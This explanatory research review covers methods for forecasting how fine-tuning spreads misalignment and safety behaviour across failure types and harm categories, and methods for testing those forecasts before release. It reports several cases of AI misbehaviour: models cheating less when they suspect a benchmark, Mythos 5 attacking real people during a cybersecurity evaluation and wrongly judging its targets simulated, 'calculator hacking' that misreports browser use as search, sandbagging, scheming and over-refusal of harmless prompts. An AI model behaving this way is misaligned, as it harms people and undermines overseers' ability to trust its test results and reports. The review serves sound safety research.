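The probability is 12% when every input is average. It rises to 48% when breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, and to 71% when the failure's base rate is too. It falls to 2% when breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation below average and the other inputs are average.

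Chen and colleagues chose a simple formula because it has to work on models stronger than any it was fitted to. More flexible methods did better on new datasets with the weaker models but worse on the stronger models.

### Better than asking a frontier model

The decomposed forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. Its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points on average.

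Frontier models did much worse when asked directly. The 17 models were each given a description of the case and 100 training examples, and they scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Self-forecasting, in which the model due for fine-tuning predicts its own behaviour, scored 0.448. The models in the test set were weaker than the frontier forecasters, so this low score may reflect weaker forecasting in general rather than a particular difficulty with predicting themselves.

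The forecasters with both scores available compare as follows:

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% for every case | 0.500 | 0.172 |
| Inkling, an open model, asked directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling after training on the outcomes of past cases | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four inputs | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The constant forecast scores 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172, and the decomposed forecaster's error is about a fifth lower, a modest improvement. Given the same four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so badly calibrated that it scored worse than the constant forecast. This may be partly because the prompts described the floor in words without giving its value.

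Another method, weak-model transfer, adds the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. This raised the AUROC of three frontier models from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weak model. The method still did worse than the decomposed forecaster, which had no results from the new dataset.

The AUROC of 0.801 is less certain than 426 cases would suggest, because those cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

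### Why breadth carried most of the forecast

Breadth has by far the largest weight in the regression, which fits the evidence on emergent misalignment. Across the datasets, breadth correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged.

But breadth and coherence are highly correlated (0.97). Removing either one alone and refitting the regression slightly improved the AUROC, while removing both lowered it from 0.797 to 0.736. (The full forecaster scores 0.797 here because these versions trained on slightly less data.) The negative weight on coherence is a side effect of this correlation and doesn't mean that coherent training towards a failure makes that failure less likely.

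The overlap also suggests that Gemini gave a dataset much the same coherence score whichever failure it was considering. The forecaster would then have little information about which failures a particular dataset causes. Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the AUROC supports this:

| Inputs | All cases | Cases with the same failure | Cases with the same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
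| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

Reading the data helped to pick out the dangerous datasets (middle column), but it didn't help to predict which failures a given dataset would cause. The AUROC for that was 0.841 with or without reading the data (last column). The base rate already captures that some failures emerge more often than others.

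The last column matters most to a developer who wants to fill in a row of a transfer matrix. The forecaster can flag a dataset that will probably cause problems and list the failures that usually appear first. It can't yet distinguish a dataset that will cause deception from one that will cause power-seeking.

It also predicts little about differences between models, since prior tendency is the only input that depends on the model. Those differences can be large. *SafeTune* (2026) measured refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data for 16 combinations of model and subject. Refusals fell in 15 of them, by amounts that depended on both the model and the subject, so the subject alone did not reliably predict the change.

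### Failures the forecaster has never met

All 16 failures appear in both the training and the test cases. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some failures from training and checking whether the forecaster can still flag them, but they haven't done this.

The base rate is the one input that the forecaster can't do without, and a new failure has no base rate. Refitting without it lowered the AUROC to 0.655, and using breadth alone gave 0.688. Performance on a new failure might be near these figures, but even these versions were fitted to the same 16 failures. A harm that nobody has described yet would also lack a base rate, and Gemini would have no definition of it to read.

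### Using forecasts to clean the data

A developer could also use the forecasts to remove dangerous examples before training. In Chen and colleagues' filtering method, the forecaster predicts which failures a dataset will cause, and a classifier given the forecast removes examples of those failures. The process repeats until no forecast is higher than it would be for clean data.

The forecasts helped the classifier catch sandbagging in a mixture where half the examples were clean, a quarter were sycophantic and a quarter showed sandbagging. Without forecasts, it caught 2% of the sandbagging examples, or 9% with a more neutral prompt. With forecasts, it caught 21%.

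The next test used 1,000 chats from UltraChat, a public dataset with no planted flaws. Filtering removed 244 of them. To check that the choice of examples mattered, Chen and colleagues also removed 244 at random. The figures show how far fine-tuning raised the rate of bad answers, in percentage points, averaged over 15 failures with any falls counted as zero:

| Model | All 1,000 chats | After forecast-based filtering | After random removal |
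| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering reduced the harm in all three models, but only Qwen's improvement is large enough to matter much, and random removal worked better for GPT-4.1. UltraChat has little misbehaviour to remove. When sycophantic examples made up 10% of the data, filtering reduced the rise by 26% in Qwen3.5 4B and by 59% in Nemotron.

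The benefit of filtering is unclear in open-ended conversations. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model holds a long conversation with another and a judge scores the result from 1 (fine) to 10 (very concerning). Training on all the chats raised the score by 0.13 and training on the filtered chats raised it by 0.09, a difference well within the margin of error. In audits limited to 10 turns instead of 30, the filtered version did slightly worse, with an increase of 0.31 against 0.26. The forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, and a model's choice among four written answers may not reflect what it would write itself.

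### Forecasts that can go down as well as up

AlignmentForecastBench can't measure the spread of safety because its labelling rule counts only increases in misbehaviour. A dataset that halves the rate of a failure gets the same label as one that leaves it unchanged. A forecast of safety must predict the direction of change, because fine-tuning can make behaviour better or worse. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming examples increased a model's stereotyping, while fine-tuning in another experiment improved the behaviour being monitored.

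Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models towards each of 24 traits, using 50 examples per trait, and measured how the other traits changed in either direction. One trait was compliance with requests to harm a particular person or group. Training on cooperation made all three models more compliant with these requests, although a forecast based on human psychology had predicted the opposite.

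They compared several ways of forecasting the changes:

| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured changes |
| --- | --- |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from descriptions of the traits and their tests | About 0.35 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| The same training in the other two models | 0.71 |

The third forecast ignores which trait the model is training on, yet it easily beats Claude. It works because fine-tuning tends to move a model in the same direction whatever the examples contain. One of the models, Qwen3.5 9B, became more willing to help with harmful requests on average across its training runs. A forecast of how safety spreads should therefore have to beat the average for each test category. Otherwise, it may only be predicting what any fine-tuning would do.

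The results from other models suggest that weak-model transfer could work, with a developer measuring a transfer matrix on small models and using it to forecast a large model's. But the standard run for harmful requests trained the models to comply, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusal training would spread similarly in different models.

### Values instead of failures

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a benchmark for the spread of good behaviour. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained four models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and tested every resulting model on all 66. Each test scenario forces a choice between two values.

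Like the shift that Domingues and colleagues used, their measure divides a rise by the largest possible rise. It also divides a fall by the starting level, so it can score changes in both directions. For the share of choices that support a value, a rise from 80% to 90% scores 0.5 and a fall from 80% to 40% scores -0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects from how similar two values were. Comparing the values' written descriptions hardly helped (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the text of example answers worked better, and comparing the model's activations on those answers worked best (0.45). If harm categories behave the same way, their names and definitions will be little help in predicting where safety training spreads, and a forecaster will need to read the actual requests and refusals. But this experiment trained models to follow general principles, which isn't the same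 as training them to refuse requests about one kind of harm.

### Models that are already safe

In the benchmarks that Stewart and colleagues audited, models passed 92% to 94% of items on the easier refusal tests and 67% on HarmBench. The easier tests leave so little room for improvement that a forecaster could predict "no improvement" every time and usually be nearly right.

One remedy is to divide each improvement by the gap to a perfect score, as Liu and colleagues did. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call the result the closed fraction in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Unlike the recovered share, it doesn't require a broadly trained model, but using it means treating perfect safety as achievable even in categories where broad training fails.

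Neither ratio helps if the model starts close to 100% safe. Going from 98% to 99% closes half the gap, but with 200 test requests that is a difference of two answers. A benchmark for the spread of safety should therefore start from helpful-only models.

### Two numbers for every category

A safety forecast also has to cover over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes safety training that made two models resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. AlignmentForecastBench includes excessive refusal among its 16 failures and has a dataset of needless refusals to answer history questions. A safety benchmark would need separate forecasts of harmful answers and needless refusals for each harm category.

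The forecaster would also have to read the whole training mixture, because Xue and colleagues found that the choice of harmless examples can determine whether a model over-refuses.

### Labels by harm category

AlignmentForecastBench counts help with any dangerous request as one failure, "harmful compliance", so it can't distinguish cybercrime from self-harm. Content filters also blocked these questions for some models, which left gaps in the results.

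Labelling requests by category is fairly easy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to sort the training and test prompts into eleven harm categories and an "other" group. After standard preference training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test requests in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, and to 16.5% in the more common ones. This suggests another simple baseline for a safety forecaster to beat, which is to predict more harmful answers in rarer categories. But the rare categories may just be harder, and the study did not test this by removing a category from the training data.

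As of December 2026, no benchmark appears to exist for predicting how safety training on one harm category will change behaviour in others. The main obstacle is the lack of measured results. Chen and colleagues' forecaster stopped improving at about 1,000 training cases. Del Pinal and colleagues tested eight narrowly trained models on six categories, which gives 40 results on categories a model was not trained on.

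A full SORRY-Bench matrix would have 1,892 off-diagonal cells, but these would be less informative than 1,892 independent cases because they would come from only 44 training runs on one starting model. Repeating the runs on several small helpful-only models and one larger one would show whether the pattern holds for a stronger model, which is the case a developer would most want to forecast.

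## Checking a forecast before a model is released

A method for forecasting how safety will spread needs to be tested on harm categories that weren't used to build it. A developer could do this with small helpful-only models long before releasing a large one. The developer would first fix the categories, test requests and judge, and write down a predicted harm rate for each held-out category. They would then train the models and measure the actual rates.

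Parts of this are established practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and simulated deployment among the company's methods. OpenAI researchers have also published forecasts of misbehaviour and scored them afterwards. Zong and colleagues left one category out of an image model's safety training, and Del Pinal and colleagues trained on one category at a time, but neither team made a numerical forecast first. The designs below are proposals that combine these methods with ordinary statistics.

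### Two designs with eight categories

In each run of a leave-one-category-out design, the developer trains the model on seven of the eight categories and tests it on the eighth. This resembles a real release, where a model trained on every known harm is exposed to a new one. In each run of a train-on-one design, the developer trains the model on a single category and tests it on the other seven.

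| | Leave one out | Train on one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 8 | 8 |
| Categories in each run's safety examples | 7 | 1 |
| Results on held-out categories | 8 | 56 |
| Most useful for estimating | How well broad training covers a new harm | Which categories help which others |

Both designs also need one model trained on all eight categories, to calculate recovered shares, so doing both takes 17 runs. Every run should use the same total number of safety examples. Otherwise, the seven-category models would be trained on one-eighth fewer examples than the broad model, as well as one fewer category.

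The 56 results from the train-on-one design contain much less information than 56 separate experiments. If one run happens to produce a model that refuses slightly more of everything, all seven of its results improve together. When results from the same run have a correlation of c, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent results:

56 / (1 + 6c)

This is 14 for a correlation of 0.5, about 10 for 0.8, and 8 for 1. The real figure could be even lower, because all the runs share a starting model and a set of test requests. Repeating each run three times would show how much of the variation is due to chance, but it wouldn't add new categories.

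### Scoring the forecasts

To test whether a forecaster works on a new category, the developer can treat cybercrime as new and remove both its column and its row from the transfer matrix. The row has to be removed because it shows what training on cybercrime does, which the forecaster could learn from. The developer fits the forecaster on the remaining 42 off-diagonal cells, uses it to predict the seven in the cybercrime column, and repeats the procedure for the other seven categories. Every other choice, such as which layer to take activations from, also has to be based only on the 42 cells.

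The Brier score suits yes-or-no outcomes. For recovered shares, the average size of the error is simpler. Del Pinal and colleagues' harassment models show how demanding an easy baseline can be. One can predict each of their five held-out categories by averaging the recovered shares of the other four:

| Held-out category | Average of the other four | Measured | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General harm | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
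| Illegal acts | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Misinformation | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Cybercrime | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Predicting the average everywhere gives an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for predicting complete spread and 0.81 for predicting none. A forecaster that gets within 0.15 of the right answer may therefore sound accurate and still do worse than predicting the average. Where a column already has measurements, their average is a second baseline.

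However, averages hide the errors that matter most, which are those that make a model look safer than it is. The baseline predicted a harm rate of about 24% for chemical and biological requests, but the measured rate was 39%. Developers should therefore report separately how often a forecast underestimates harm, and by how much.

With eight categories, a forecaster no better than the baseline would still win at least six comparisons by luck about 14% of the time, and at least seven about 3.5% of the time. So a forecaster needs to win at least seven to provide reasonable evidence that it works, and that evidence applies only to categories like those eight.

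### What a perfect score leaves open

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still have a harm rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance that n independent requests produce no harmful answers is

(1 - p)ⁿ

For a rate of 1% and 300 requests, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%. No harmful answers in 300 trials therefore still allows a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. A handy approximation for the highest rate still allowed is 3/n, though it runs slightly high for small tests:

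| Requests, none answered harmfully | Highest rate still allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row uses the size of the general-harm category in Del Pinal and colleagues' test, which is 18 requests. A model could pass all 18 and still answer one in seven such requests harmfully. The researchers made each request five times, so the true upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is between 3.3%, if all 90 answers were independent, and 15%.

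A developer who wants 95% confidence in all eight categories at once needs about 505 requests in each instead of 300. The requests must also be a random sample of what people ask in that category. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests would be closer to ten trials than to 300.

Forecasts of low harm rates are harder to check because they require more requests. A few dozen requests are enough to distinguish a predicted harm rate of 30% from one of 60%, but distinguishing 0.1% from 0.5% takes thousands. This is another reason to test forecasters on helpful-only models.

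### From small models to large ones

Seventeen runs on a commercial-sized model would be very expensive, so a developer would run the designs on small models and hope the pattern holds for larger ones.

Hunter and colleagues got their best forecasts from results in other models, and transfer measured in weak models also helped. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only two of the largest models, so tests on small models alone could have missed it. None of these experiments measured how refusals spread.

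The developer could repeat the designs at three sizes, such as 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and use the results from the two smaller models to forecast those for the largest. If the categories that benefit most at 8 billion differ from those at 70 billion, the developer has little reason to trust the pattern for a still larger model. To save money, the developer could instead do a single run on the largest model it can afford, leaving the most concerning category out of the training.

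### When the model suspects a test

A second problem with large models is that they now often suspect they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling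 it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the wrong objective moved the results strongly in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

Other evidence suggests a direct effect in one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. The models could also learn from the line that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it may have reduced cheating by revealing the objective, as Hsu and Arnesen's results would suggest.

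Developers report how often models are aware of being tested more readily than they report how that awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that this awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but gave almost no estimate of how much or in which direction it changed the model's behaviour.

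The recovered share for a held-out harm category may come out too high. A bare list of harmful requests looks like a safety test, so a model might refuse a request about an unfamiliar harm in the list but answer the same request in the middle of an ordinary conversation. A developer could check for this by making every held-out request in both settings and comparing the harm rates.

The opposite mistake is to excuse bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. In reruns, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.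 They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

### Replaying real conversations

Users also ask for things that no taxonomy lists. Deployment simulation deals with this, and with much of the problem of test awareness, by using real conversations as the test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they do it at OpenAI:

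1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind. Its rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Its main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. For five of the harm categories, the numbers of harmful answers per 100,000 were:

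| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exact. For harassment, simply assuming that nothing would change would have been much closer.

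OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts across releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the harm categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

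But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer in 11 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is off by at least that factor in all 11. It also selects categories by how much their rates changed, which nobody knows before release.

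OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected two errors, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

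GPT-5.2 also rarely identified the replayed conversations as tests. When asked to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests.

Nobody has to name a harm before sampling the conversations, which is the main advantage for harms that safety training never covered. The automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared. But this is a single, fairly common case, and the search looked for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, not new topics of harmful request.

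Rare requests are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If one message in 10,000 asks for help with some new harm and the model answers 4% of those harmfully, there is one harmful answer in 250,000 messages. The simulation would probably miss it, though developers would want to know about a 4% harm rate. A few hundred targeted requests would reveal the problem, but only if somebody had thought to write them. Old conversations also contain no requests about harms that didn't exist when they took place.

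Deployment simulation needs a trained model, so it can check a forecast of spread but can't replace a forecast made from the training data. The published results don't measure spread, since OpenAI presumably trained these models on most of the categories it tracks.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

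Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a harm category was new to the model. This was the problem with the *aiXamine* scores, and it also applies to the results by harm category in the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI released with GPT-5.4. It is unclear whether any developer publishes results for a category that it deliberately left out of safety training.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that independent assessors should examine a model's training as well as the finished model. It proposes three levels of access. Assessors could test versions of the model saved during training, inspect the training data, or review a log of what the developer noticed during training and changed in response.

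Apollo argues that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, may appear midway through training and be invisible by the end. The same access would help with harm categories, although Apollo doesn't discuss them. Inspecting the data is the only way to confirm that a held-out category was absent from it. The log would show whether the developer added examples of that category after seeing a poor result, in which case it is no longer held out.

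Apollo expects assessments to cause little delay to releases, since assessors can work while training continues. It considers trade secrets and the lack of any tested method bigger obstacles, and suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard.

Some outside evaluators already examine training as well as finished models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, considered the incentives that companies' training processes create, and put little weight on benchmarks of how readily models misbehave. In November 2026, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research group Transluce, set out the terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will be able to read many transcripts from past training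 runs. OpenAI decides on any further access and can ask for redactions, but Transluce may report what OpenAI refused and whether this affected its conclusions. The review concentrates on deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score), so it probably won't show how refusals spread between harm categories.
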